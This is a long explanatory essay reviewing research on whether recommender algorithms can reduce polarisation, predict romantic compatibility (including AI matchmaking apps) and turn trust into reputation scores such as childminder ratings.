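The overall fall in polarisation is small. On a thermometer scale from 0 to 100, people felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo two and a half years of growth. The reduction is less than 4 percent of the gap, and the thermometer result on its own just misses statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

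The polarisation result could plausibly be due to chance. The team named ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant result even if the rankers have no effect. The estimate is a little over two standard errors from zero, which isn't enough to dismiss this possibility. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, though they were all compared with the same control group. General trust in other people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100.

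The evidence that people's experience got worse is statistically stronger, at about three standard errors. Stray and colleagues describe this as an increase in negative experiences. But their index combines two bad experiences (being affected negatively and seeing content that is bad for the world) with two good ones (connecting meaningfully and learning something useful), so people may have had fewer good experiences instead.

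*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's plain account of its results, offers two explanations for the worse user experience. The team never did a proper round of user testing, and seeing more news about the other side may be depressing. The second explanation fits the table, where adding news reduced polarisation the most and also worsened the experience the most. The trade-off may not be inevitable, because the ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarisation about as much without clearly worsening users' experience.

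Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, where people had been spending about three minutes a day in the browser. The team doesn't know why. The rise counts against the assumption that any departure from a platform's own ranking must reduce engagement, but it isn't evidence that people preferred the new feed.

The new rankers also depended on proxies, and any proxy used in place of engagement needs to be checked to see what it measures. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance, but dropped the software meant to detect it after finding that it mostly measured comment length. They also didn't systematically check the language model's ratings of what both parties would find interesting.

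### A shorter, stronger dose

An earlier experiment makes the fall in polarisation more believable. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of them counted as harmful. For a week, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, and each group had its own control group.

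People who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are hard to explain unless the posts themselves affect how people feel, although each estimate is only just significant. Those who saw fewer also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) while using the feed. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

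Stray and colleagues treat the 2.1 degrees as similar to their own 1.5, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of the change in the larger study seems to have come from people cooling towards their own side, so its effect on feelings about opponents was probably a good deal smaller than in the one-week experiment.

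That isn't surprising given how much of each person's feed the researchers could change. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people who saw plenty of politics and asked them to use X in the browser every day. Participants averaged 44 minutes a day, and to reduce their exposure, the researchers removed about 91 percent of the harmful posts from what they saw. In the six-month study, by contrast, the extension recorded about 8.5 minutes of use a day across all three sites.

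The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement. People who saw fewer harmful posts liked and reposted less, liking 4.15 percent of posts compared with 4.96 percent in the control group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small. A platform couldn't conclude from this that it could make the change without losing engagement.

### What no change in well-being means

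None of the five rankers in the six-month study had a detectable effect on well-being. Stray and colleagues measured well-being by asking five standard questions about the past two weeks, such as how often people had felt cheerful, calm or rested. The combined estimate was −0.003 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03.

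If the rankers had improved the average participant's well-being by a tenth of a standard deviation, the study would almost certainly have detected it. But the effect on polarisation was only 0.027, and the results are consistent with a benefit to well-being of that size. The study therefore shows that any average effect on well-being was small, but not that the rankers changed people's feelings about politics without affecting their well-being.

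An average can also hide benefits to a small group. If a ranker raised well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one person in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the study could easily miss it. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might benefit greatly from a feed without diet videos, while most people noticed no difference.

The extension also probably didn't affect most of what participants saw, especially on their phones, since half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Nor could it change what other people posted. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects on polarisation if a whole platform adopts one of these rankers, because politicians and journalists might start writing for it. That's plausible, but no experiment on separate individuals can test it.

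Platforms' experience suggests that well-being is hard to affect through ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on such broad outcomes are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a large change meant to promote meaningful interactions, and found no difference in general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of people comparing themselves badly with others fell by 2 percent, but well-being didn't change. One platform advised aiming at something narrow, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact with strangers.

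This counts against the reformers' case, but less than it seems to, because a feed can help people keep up with friends or understand an election without making them measurably more cheerful. Asking about those things would be a fairer test of whether the feed serves what they care about. The index of experiences was the closest thing in the study to such a test, and the new rankers did slightly worse on it than the old ones.

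### Who chooses the values

All of these signals depend on somebody's judgement about what is good for people. This is obvious for quality scores, but it is also true of surveys, which seem more democratic, because companies write the questions. Platforms at the workshop had tested different wordings to find ones whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Fighting misinformation may well be a good aim, but it is odd to present the result as what users asked for when the company picked the question based on the answers.

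Polarisation is also a contested target. Someone who believes that the other party threatens democracy may not want software to make them feel warmer towards it, or cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such work raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it. But their measure would show a smaller gap both for someone who had become more open-minded and for someone who had stopped caring, so it can't be used to distinguish the two outcomes.

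Letting users choose avoids some of these problems but creates others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that people might filter out every value they dislike, and suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from the population norm, though someone would have to set those limits. Using Schwartz's list of values is also a choice, and a language model trained mostly on Western text may interpret posts in a Western way.

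Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on the social network Bluesky and related apps pick or create feeds of this kind. With competing feeds, no single company would choose for everyone, but the default setting would still matter a great deal. According to internal Meta figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. Most people did undo a default they presumably disliked, but about a third kept the setting the company chose. The share keeping the defaults would probably be higher if people had nineteen sliders to adjust.

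## Whether an algorithm can predict who will suit whom

Users of a feed can be asked about a post they have just read, but a dating app has to predict how two people will get on before they have met. Users asked in advance what they want may not know. Matchmaking companies still promise more than most recommenders do, because they say they can find the people who would suit a particular customer. Psychologists have spent about twenty years collecting evidence on whether anyone can do that.

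### Three parts of liking

One person's liking for another has three parts: how much the first person likes people in general, how much people in general like the second, and the particular liking that those two tendencies don't explain. Psychologists call variation in the third part relationship variance.

Suppose three women each go on a short date with the same three men, and rate them from 1 to 9:

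| | Dan | Ed | Finn | Her average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Rosa | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Tess | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| His average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The average of all nine ratings is 5. The ratings Priya gives average 1 point above that and the ratings Finn receives average 1 point below it, so their general tendencies predict that she will give him 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. She gives him 7, so her particular liking for him is +2. Rosa's is −2, because the same calculation predicts 4 and she gives him 2. The starting guess for Joe's rating of *Titanic* used the same method, and the fit between viewer and film was whatever remained.

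An app that could predict only general tendencies would recommend Dan to all three women. Rosa and Tess would be happy with that, but Priya likes him least of the three, and Dan would have to reply to all three women.

Customers pay to be matched with somewho appeals to them more than to other people, and who feels the same way about them. It isn't hard to work out who is popular in a group, but finding such a match is much harder. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) points out that an algorithm could do some good even without finding one, by leaving out people who dislike nearly everyone or whom hardly anyone likes.

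### Twelve dates of four minutes

Joel and colleagues tested whether questionnaires can predict who will particularly like whom. They held speed-dating events for 163 undergraduates in 2005 and another 187 in 2007. A week or two beforehand, each student spent half an hour answering questions about their personality, values, past relationships, attractiveness and ideal partner. The answers yielded 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second. Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex. After each date, they reported how much they liked the person, how attracted they felt and how likely they were to say yes.

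Particular liking was the largest of the three parts, so there was plenty for an algorithm to predict. It accounted for 31 to 36 percent of the variation in the ratings, compared with 23 to 26 percent for how much people appealed to others and 12 to 14 percent for how much they liked others in general. The rest was measurement error.

The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees (5,000 here). Each tree sorts dates by a series of questions, such as whether the woman scores above 6 for extraversion and then whether the man wants an extravert, until it reaches a prediction. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data and picks each question from a random subset of the measures. The researchers then score the forest on data its trees haven't seen. The method suits this problem because it can find combinations that nobody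 thought to look for. For example, it could detect whether anxious men particularly liked traditional women.

A model's score is 1 minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the variance of what it is predicting. A perfect model scores 100 percent, and one that predicts the average for every pair scores 0.

| What the model predicted | From questionnaires before the dates | From impressions after them |
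| --- | --- | --- |
| How much someone liked people in general | 4 to 18% | 72 to 83% |
| How much people in general liked someone | 7 to 27% | 92 to 94% |
| One person's particular liking for another | −5 to 1% | 16 to 29% |

The negative scores mean that the predictions were worse than they would have been if the model had ignored the questionnaire answers. In one model of the men's particular liking in 2005, the mean squared error was 1.90 and the variance was about 1.82, which gives a score between −4 and −5 percent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet* quotes Samantha Joel as saying that she had expected more than 100 predictors to explain at least some of the variance.

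The models had some success predicting the general tendencies. Students who thought they were attractive appealed to more of their dates, and students who expected to be choosy were choosier. These patterns also held when the team trained models on the 2005 students and applied them to the 2007 students. The predictions had correlations of 0.19 and 0.26 with the two general tendencies, but for particular liking the correlations were −0.06 for men and 0.02 for women.

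A result of zero could mean that the method is bad at finding this kind of effect, so the researchers ran two checks. In the first, they gave the forests the students' impressions after each date, which predicted 16 to 29 percent of particular liking. This check is fairly weak, because the best predictor was feeling chemistry with the other person, which is close to saying that you like them. For the second, more convincing check, the researchers simulated speed-dating data in which liking did depend on combinations of one person's preferences and the other's traits. The forests detected those combinations about as well as a standard regression that had the right ones built in, and they still performed well after the researchers added irrelevant measures.

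The forests could still have missed effects much smaller than the ones in the simulated data. Joel and colleagues accept that particular liking may depend on many combinations of traits, each with a tiny effect, which would take many thousands of participants to detect. Each group had only about 1,000 pairs. A dating company with millions of users might find patterns that they couldn't.

The students were also very similar to each other. In a more varied group, age, religion and social class would probably help predict who likes whom, since most 20-year-olds would rather date another 20-year-old than someone of 40. Liking after four minutes also differs from compatibility over years, so an algorithm that can't predict first impressions might still be good at finding people who would get on well if they became a couple. To test that, researchers would have to question people before they met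 and then follow them as couples, and in 2017 Joel and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

For today's apps, the most important gap is probably that the forests learned only from questionnaires. An app can also use people's messages, or what they report after a first date, which may well work better. But unlike a film, a person can be funny with one date and dull with another. *Sharing and Receiving Eye-Contact Predicts Mate Choice After a 5-Minute Conversation* (Hoffmann, Schiestl and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 30 men and 30 women, who had four speed-dates each. People were more likely to choose the dates with whom they had shared more eye contact, which no profile could have included because it happened during the date.

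### What people say they want

Most dating services ask people to describe their ideal partner. In the Taipei Times (2023), the psychologist Paul Eastwick, one of the researchers on the speed-dating study, compares this to ordering dinner and then swapping plates with the next table. He thinks people are just as likely to enjoy the other table's food. Nautilus' *Your Romantic Ideals Don’t Predict Who Your Future Partner Will Be* describes a study by Jehan Sparks and colleagues that also found negligible evidence that people desire partners who fit their own ideals.

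A much larger study has since found a small effect. Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits would be in an ideal partner, then rated their own partner on the same traits or, if single, the person they would most like to be with. They also reported how romantically interested they were in that person.

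Nearly everyone wants a kind partner and likes kind people, so a kind partner will seem to match almost anybody's list. Eastwick and colleagues therefore subtracted the average for each trait from every rating. Suppose people on average give ambition 6 out of 11 in an ideal partner and Lena gives it 9, which is 3 above average. If the average partner scores 7 for ambition and Lena's scores 9, he is 2 above average on a trait she wants more than most people do. The researchers correlated the two sets of differences across all 35 traits to give each person a single matching score.

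People whose matching score was one standard deviation higher were 0.19 standard deviations more interested in their partner. The figure fell to 0.11 once the researchers controlled for how well the partner fitted what people in general want. For single traits, the effect averaged 0.04.

Effects this small can still be useful to an app with many candidates. Suppose the app could score people this accurately before they met, and picked the best of 100 for Lena. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top scorer is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so Lena's expected interest in him would be 0.19 × 2.5, or about 0.48 standard deviations above average. That is more interest than she would have in roughly 68 of the 100. With the lower figure of 0.11, it would be about 61. The app would improve on a random pick, but would still be far from able to find the right person for her.

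An actual app would probably do worse, because the participants were describing people they already knew. People in love may see their partner as closer to their ideal than the partner is. They may also change their ideal to fit the partner, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, because the effects were similar among 189 people who had described their ideals while single and had a new partner about three and a half months later.

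People also misjudged what mattered to them. Both men and women, but especially women, said attractiveness mattered less to them than it did. Women overestimated how much they cared about earning potential, and men underestimated how much they cared. An app could correct for errors that most people make in the same direction, but that would help it predict who is popular rather than who suits whom.

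Unlike speed-daters, many couples know each other for weeks or months before they get together. *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2022) followed 208 single people for seven months as they considered 1,065 potential partners. Random forest models gave modest support to the idea that certain kinds of people are drawn to certain kinds of partner, which is slightly more encouraging than the speed-dating result. The study found no sign that people preferred partners who matched their ideals.

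Interest was higher when participants found someone exciting, wanted to be near them or thought the interest was mutual, none of which an app could measure beforehand. Eastwick told Nikos-Rose of the University of California, Davis, that outsiders' ratings of the potential partners' attractiveness didn't show which ones participants wanted. That may be partly because the participants had already ruled out people they found unattractive.

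### What happy couples have in common

Some companies promise a lasting relationship rather than a good first date. Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, combined 43 studies of 11,196 couples, which followed them for 14 months on average. They used random forests to predict how satisfied each person was with the relationship at the start:

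| What the model used | Variation in satisfaction explained |
| --- | --- |
| The person's own traits | 19% |
| The partner's traits | 5% |
| Both people's traits | 21% |
| The person's own view of the relationship | 45% |
| The partner's view of the relationship | 15% |
| All of these | 44% |

The third row matters most to a matchmaker, since traits are what it can measure before two people meet. Knowing both people's traits added only 2 percentage points to what the person's own traits explained. The gain should have been much larger if happiness depended heavily on how the two people's traits combined. No model accounted for more than 5 percent of the changes in satisfaction over time.

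The 45 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the couples study was partly using satisfaction to predict satisfaction. The figure comes from questions such as how much people appreciate their partner and how committed they think their partner is. Someone who is happy may report plenty of hugs without having counted them. In *Predicting relationship quality with itself?*, Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) gave 34 common relationship measures to 3,439 Americans and found that one overall feeling about the relationship accounted for most of what the measures had in common.

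It also included only people who had already chosen each other. Badly matched pairs may never have become couples, or may have split up before researchers reached them. These figures could therefore understate how much compatibility matters, just as a study of only professional basketball players would understate how much height matters in basketball.

A smaller study, *Machine learning meets partner matching* (Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe, 2019), had similar results to the large one. It used personality questionnaires to predict how 192 people's relationships would be going four years later. Its models explained 37 percent of the variation in relationship quality, mostly from the person's own personality. The partner's personality and the similarity between the two added nothing. It therefore seems easier to predict whether someone will be content in a relationship than which partner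 will suit them.

Politics may be an exception. *Why opposites don't attract* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study by the psychologist Marta Kowal of 41,606 people in 74 countries. The further apart people thought they and their partner were politically, the less happy they were, whichever of them was further to the left. For kindness, similarity mattered less than having a partner who seemed very kind, ideally kinder than oneself. The study can't show causation, and each person described both themselves and their partner. But an app can easily ask about politics, which two students on a four-minute date may never discuss.

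Other studies compare couples who met online with couples who met elsewhere, and their results conflict. *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* (John Cacioppo and colleagues, 2013) surveyed about 19,000 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Those who had met online were slightly more satisfied and slightly less likely to have broken up (about 6 percent, against 8 percent of the others). The dating company eHarmony funded the study. *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal and colleagues, 2025) found small differences in the opposite direction across 50 countries.

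Neither result is much evidence about algorithms, because people who use dating sites differ from people who don't, and the sites introduce them to far more people than they would otherwise meet. A site that introduced its members at random might produce happy marriages too.

### Matchmakers that hold a conversation

The newest dating products replace the questionnaire with a conversation. On Known, a user talks to an AI voice for about 15 minutes about their upbringing, past relationships and what they are looking for. The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) follows one user, Marie Lansley, who received a match weeks after her conversation, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay the US$15 it would have cost to meet him.

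Hindustan Times' *Cheat code*, from July 2026, describes several others. Wavelength has a companion called Wave that chats with users and suggests people to them. Knot.Dating's interviewer asks users how they would spend their days on a desert island, and the company says it also analyses their tone and how fast they speak. On Flutrr, a client's AI avatar can chat with the avatars of possible partners. Larger companies are developing similar products. Tinder was running a feature called Chemistry in Australia and New Zealand, Bumble had an assistant called Bee, and the founder of Hinge was preparing to launch an app called Overtone.

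Wavelength's co-founder says most people don't know what kind of partner they need, which fits the research on ideals but is also a reason to doubt matchmakers that mainly ask people what they want. Flutrr's founder accepts that clients still have to talk and date for themselves. The bots tend to pair hikers with hikers, but Joel and colleagues' speed-dating paper cites earlier studies in which similarity had a negligible effect on attraction.

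Both newspapers report what founders say and how a few users felt, but neither compares the AI's matches with matches made another way. One user felt that Wave really understood her, but she hadn't found a partner after it suggested more than 30 people. That doesn't show Wave is bad at matching, since most introductions don't lead to a relationship, whoever makes them.

*Love First, Know Later* (Shang, Yan and Liu, 2025) comes closest to testing chatting avatars. It used records of 8,378 speed-dates from 2002 to 2004. One language model turned each participant's profile into a character description of 300 to 500 words, and another acted out the date. An "observer" model then read the conversation and rated how compatible the two characters were.

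The researchers measured how often the system gave a higher score to a pair who had said yes to each other than to a pair who hadn't. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The simulated dates were right 60 percent of the time, and logistic regression on the profiles, a simple statistical method, was right 61 percent of the time. On a second measure of accuracy, the simulation scored 0.67 and the regression 0.66, so simulating the dates added essentially nothing. Even the 60 percent may owe a lot to popularity, because two people are more likely to match if both appeal to nearly everyone.

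Shang and colleagues also tried to tell married couples from divorced ones. The system scored 92 percent on the first measure, but the regression scored 100 percent. Both could use answers to 54 questions about things like trust and how the couple handled conflict. Nobody can answer those questions before they have been in the relationship.

The team also proves that the matches would approach the best possible ones as the avatars behaved more like the people they represent. The proof assumes that relationships depend on a few critical moments in which people act consistently. It doesn't help much in practice, because making the avatars behave like the real people is the hard part. Better language models should produce more realistic conversations, and the ones in this test are now well out of date. But an avatar is based only on the profile and whatever the model can infer about similar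 people. If the profile doesn't mention that Finn goes quiet around confident people, his avatar may chat easily with them.

The speed-dating result doesn't rule out that these products work, because a long spoken interview could supply some of what the profile leaves out. A company could test its product fairly cheaply by introducing some pairs on its algorithm's advice and others at random from among people who meet each other's basic requirements, then asking everyone how the first date went. If each person went on several dates, the company could separate liking for a particular person from that person's general popularity, as the psychologists did.

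### Loving a person and not a list

Some philosophers would doubt the project of predicting who will suit whom even if the predictions improved. Suppose Priya loves Finn because he is funny, patient and good with children. She would then have the same reason to love anyone else with those qualities, and a better reason to love someone funnier. She would also have less reason to love him if an illness made him irritable. Most people who love someone don't think this way.

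Niko Kolodny argues in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003) that Priya's reason for loving Finn is the relationship itself, including the history they share. On this view, she wouldn't accept an exact copy of him because the copy never sat up with her when her father was dying. J. David Velleman explains this differently in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999). He thinks love responds to the value Finn has simply as a person, which, following Kant, he distinguishes from the kind of value that allows one thing to replace another. Priya came to see Finn's value as a person through his jokes and the way he walks.

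Everyone has the value that Velleman describes, so it is hard to see on his account why Priya loves Finn and not Ed. Kolodny can easily explain that, but he has more trouble explaining how love begins, because two people on a first date have no history to value.

If Kolodny is right, a compatibility score leaves out what will eventually matter most to the couple, their shared history, and more data wouldn't fix this because that history hasn't happened yet. The psychologists' results are consistent with this view but don't establish it. In the speed-dating paper, Joel and colleagues suggest that couples bond through shared experiences that depend partly on chance, such as confiding in each other and getting through difficulties.

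But someone can make a good introduction without knowing why the two people will love each other in ten years. A friend arranging seats at a dinner only has to put together two people who are likely to enjoy the conversation and are both free to meet again. Kolodny's argument is about the reasons people have for loving someone once they are together, so that person's qualities can still explain why they wanted a second date.

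This is a good defence of dating apps, but it supports a more modest product than many of them advertise. An app can rule out people who live too far away or don't want children, and can introduce its users to people they would never otherwise have met. Since one person's particular liking for another seems to appear mainly in person, an app would probably do more good by helping people meet sooner than by refining its scores. Known charges US$15 for that meeting, which would tell two people the most about whether they suit each other, though the fee may also discourage those who aren't serious.

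The defence also applies only to people the app introduces. An app that can predict who is popular, but not who will like whom in particular, will tend to show Dan to everyone and Finn to hardly anyone, so Priya may never meet the man she would have liked best. If the app reserved a few introductions for people with low scores, she would have a chance of meeting him.

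## Whether trust can be scored

A disappointing first date wastes an evening, but a parent who picks the wrong childminder risks far more and won't be there to notice. Suppose Maya needs someone to look after her two-year-old son while she works. A website shows her Ruth, who averages 4.9 stars from 60 families, and Joan, who has 5 stars from two. Maya can learn something from these ratings, but how much they have to do with trust depends on what trust is.

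### Trusting someone and relying on them

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, which gives them a chance to do harm, and expecting them not to take it. Someone who trusts can therefore be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who merely relied on his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

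Baier thinks trust usually involves handing over something one cares about, along with some freedom to decide how to look after it. Maya can't write instructions for every tantrum, so she has to leave a good deal to Ruth's judgement. But that freedom has limits. In Baier's example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it.

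Ratings can record much of this, including whether Ruth turned up on time and whether she overstepped. Good will is harder to rate, because a childminder who is fond of the children and one who fears a bad review may behave identically whenever a parent could find out. Baier also thinks the special danger of trust is harm that nobody has noticed yet, or disguised ill will. Parents can't rate harm they haven't noticed, and a two-year-old is too young to tell them about it.

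But trust may not require good will. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor simply for being professional. If that is enough, ratings can capture more of what matters, because professionalism shows in what people do. Maya probably wants a childminder who is professional and also cares about her son.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes another kind of trust, arguing that to trust something can be to stop asking whether it will do its job. Experienced climbers trust a rope in this way when they no longer think about it. Evidence alone doesn't produce this attitude. After another driver hit him head-on, Nguyen's opinion of the average driver didn't change, but he could no longer drive without suspicion.

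Maya could therefore have good reasons to trust Ruth, such as a score of 4.9, and still check her phone all afternoon. A platform could record how often she checks. If Maya looked at the nursery camera 20 times in the first week and twice in the tenth, the drop would be a reasonable proxy for Nguyen's kind of trust. But it would describe Maya's state of mind, not whether Ruth deserved her trust, and the platform could collect this data only after Maya had hired Ruth.

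### From ratings to a score

Most reputation systems start by asking both sides of a completed deal to rate each other. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes how this works on a large online labour market, where employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry. The employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Skills and quality of work each count for 20 percent of the score, and availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation each count for 15 percent. A worker who got 5 for everything except a 3 for keeping to schedule would score 4.7 for that job.

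The platform then averages a worker's scores across jobs, weighting each by how much the employer paid. It shows a lifetime score and, more prominently, a score for the last six months, presumably so that workers with a good reputation have to keep doing good work.

Weighting ratings by price makes sense for programming but would be a poor choice for childcare. Suppose one family pays Ruth £1,900 over several months and gives her 5 stars, and another pays her £100 for two evenings and gives her 1. Her score would be 4.8, but Maya would want to know what happened on those two evenings.

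Joan's perfect score raises a different problem, because it comes from only two families. A common remedy is to add imaginary ratings, each equal to the site's average, to everyone's record. If the average is 4.7 and the site adds ten such ratings, Joan's score falls to 4.75 and Ruth's only to 4.87, which puts Ruth ahead.

The site can display the result and let Maya weigh it herself, or add it to a ranking formula alongside distance and price. It can also hide everyone below a cutoff. The choice matters most for newcomers, because a childminder who is hidden can't get the ratings she needs to rise above the cutoff.

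### What a good reputation changes

People tend to trust others who resemble them, so without scores Maya might choose a childminder of her own age and background. In *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users* (2017), Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues tested whether a good reputation can outweigh this tendency. They invited 100,000 American users of Airbnb, the home-rental site, to play an investment game, and 8,906 signed up.

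Each player had 100 credits and saw five profiles, supposedly of other Airbnb users. Players could keep their credits or invest them in any of the five. The researchers told players that invested credits would triple and that the recipient could return a share or keep everything. Credits improved a player's chance of winning one of 100 prizes of $100, so players had a reason to choose carefully.

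The researchers had invented the profiles. Some matched the player's age group, sex, marital status and home state, while others differed on one, two or all four. Four of the five profiles had similar reputations, measured by stars and number of reviews. The fifth differed from the player on all four characteristics, and was shown to some players with a worse reputation than the rest and to others with a better one.

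Among profiles with similar reputations, players invested less in people who differed more from them. But with a better reputation, the fifth profile received about 15 credits more than the profile that matched the player completely. With a worse reputation, it received about 6 credits fewer than an equally different person with an ordinary reputation.

Abrahao and colleagues then looked at a million real requests to stay in Airbnb homes. Guests and hosts differed more in age and sex when the host had better ratings and more reviews. This fits the experiment, though well-rated hosts may also have nicer homes that appeal to all sorts of people.

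The game comes fairly close to Baier's kind of trust because it had only one round. A selfish recipient would have kept everything, so players who invested in the hope of a return had to expect some decency. The experiment is good evidence that scores change whom people trust, but because the recipients didn't exist, it couldn't test whether the highly rated ones would have been more generous and so deserved that trust.

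There are two further reasons for caution about Maya's case. Players who disliked risk invested less in the highly rated stranger, and most parents are presumably warier with a child than with game credits. The profiles also left out race, religion and class, which Abrahao and colleagues think could have larger effects. One of the researchers worked for Airbnb.

A score can also pass prejudice from earlier users to later ones. *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* warns that reputation scores often reflect the biases of the people who give the ratings, and can then reinforce them. If some families mark Joan down for her accent, Maya, who may not share their prejudice, will see a lower score and not know why.

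### Why almost everyone has five stars

Ruth's 4.9 would mean more if low scores were common. On eBay, the median seller has 100 percent positive feedback, and even a seller at the 10th percentile has 98.2 percent. In early 2017, nearly 90 percent of UberX trips in Chicago got five stars.

High scores could simply mean that people are happy. Filippas and colleagues could test this because they had many years of ratings from the labour market. The share of workers with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years, so a perfect rating went from singling out about the top third of workers to excluding only the bottom 15 percent.

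For ten months of that period, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. The average private rating fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 percent gave at least four stars in public, but almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

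The written comments support the same conclusion. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers trained a model on early comments to predict their star ratings, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more favourable, so some of the improvement was probably real, but more than half of the rise in scores came from employers lowering their standards.

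Some employers told the platform they rated workers generously because they feared retaliation, and others because they didn't want to harm the worker. Workers can't answer a bad rating with another, because the platform shows both sides' ratings at the same time, but they can still complain or refuse to help later.

Generosity alone would explain why scores are high, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that a given score does more harm as other people's scores rise. When a third of workers have five stars, a four is respectable. When nearly all of them do, a four can make it harder for someone to get work, so a kind employer who would once have given a four now gives a five. That makes fours rarer, which gives the next employer even more reason to avoid giving one.

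A change on the platform helped to separate the two motives. After the ten months, the platform began showing future employers each worker's average private rating. It released the ratings in batches, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which. The private ratings began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Employers who feared only retaliation would have had little reason to change their ratings. Not wanting to do harm therefore seems to be the more important cause, and anonymity won't remove it. At the rate Filippas and colleagues observed, the average private rating would have reached the maximum in about seven years.

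They expect more inflation where dealings are personal, which would make ratings less useful to Maya. A parent who has had tea with Ruth every Friday will find it hard to give her three stars, especially if Ruth's income depends on it. Inflated ratings are still informative, because more than 70 percent of the employers who would definitely not rehire a worker gave fewer than four stars. Maya should probably ignore the difference between 4.8 and 4.9, but take a cluster of low ratings very seriously.

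She could also read the comments, which seem to have stayed more informative than the stars. That may change, because a language model can write a warm, detailed review in seconds, whether for a childminder inventing customers or for a real parent who wants help with the wording. Accepting reviews only after a paid booking, as the labour market does, makes it much harder to invent customers, but it doesn't stop genuine reviews from all sounding equally delighted.

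### Trust that grows from taking risks

Even honest ratings would only describe how Ruth treated other families. Many sociologists think trust between two people grows from risks they take with each other. If they are right, there is no trust to measure before the two people meet.

*Risk and trust in social exchange* (Molm, Takahashi and Peterson, 2000) reports an experiment comparing people who negotiated their exchanges with people who did things for each other without any agreement to reciprocate. The second group came to trust each other more and felt more committed, probably because returning a favour that one could have ignored reveals much more about a person's character than keeping a binding agreement does.

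If so, a reputation system might even hinder trust. When Ruth stays late because Maya's train has broken down, Maya may wonder whether Ruth did it out of kindness or for the review. In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara cites research in which enforcing cooperation weakened people's own motivation to cooperate. Something similar may have happened on Couchsurfing, whose members put up travellers for free. Stanford News (2015) reports that Paolo Parigi and Karen Cook, who also worked on the Airbnb study, found that accumulating ratings made relationships easier to start but, past a certain point, weaker.

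Defenders of scores can accept all of this, because a score only has to make the first risk small enough to take. Suppose a trial afternoon goes badly with one in ten unknown childminders but one in fifty highly rated ones, and Maya won't accept a risk above one in twenty. She would never try anyone without scores, but Ruth's high rating persuades her to leave her son with Ruth for an afternoon while she works upstairs, and then for a day. From then on, she can also judge Ruth from her own experience.

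Nguyen's climbers learn to trust a rope in much the same way. Beginners usually know from reading that modern ropes don't break in normal use, but many can't stop worrying. In one training method, they jump off just above their last anchor point again and again until they are bored, then climb a little higher and repeat. The reading doesn't make them trust the rope, but few people would make the first jump without that knowledge.

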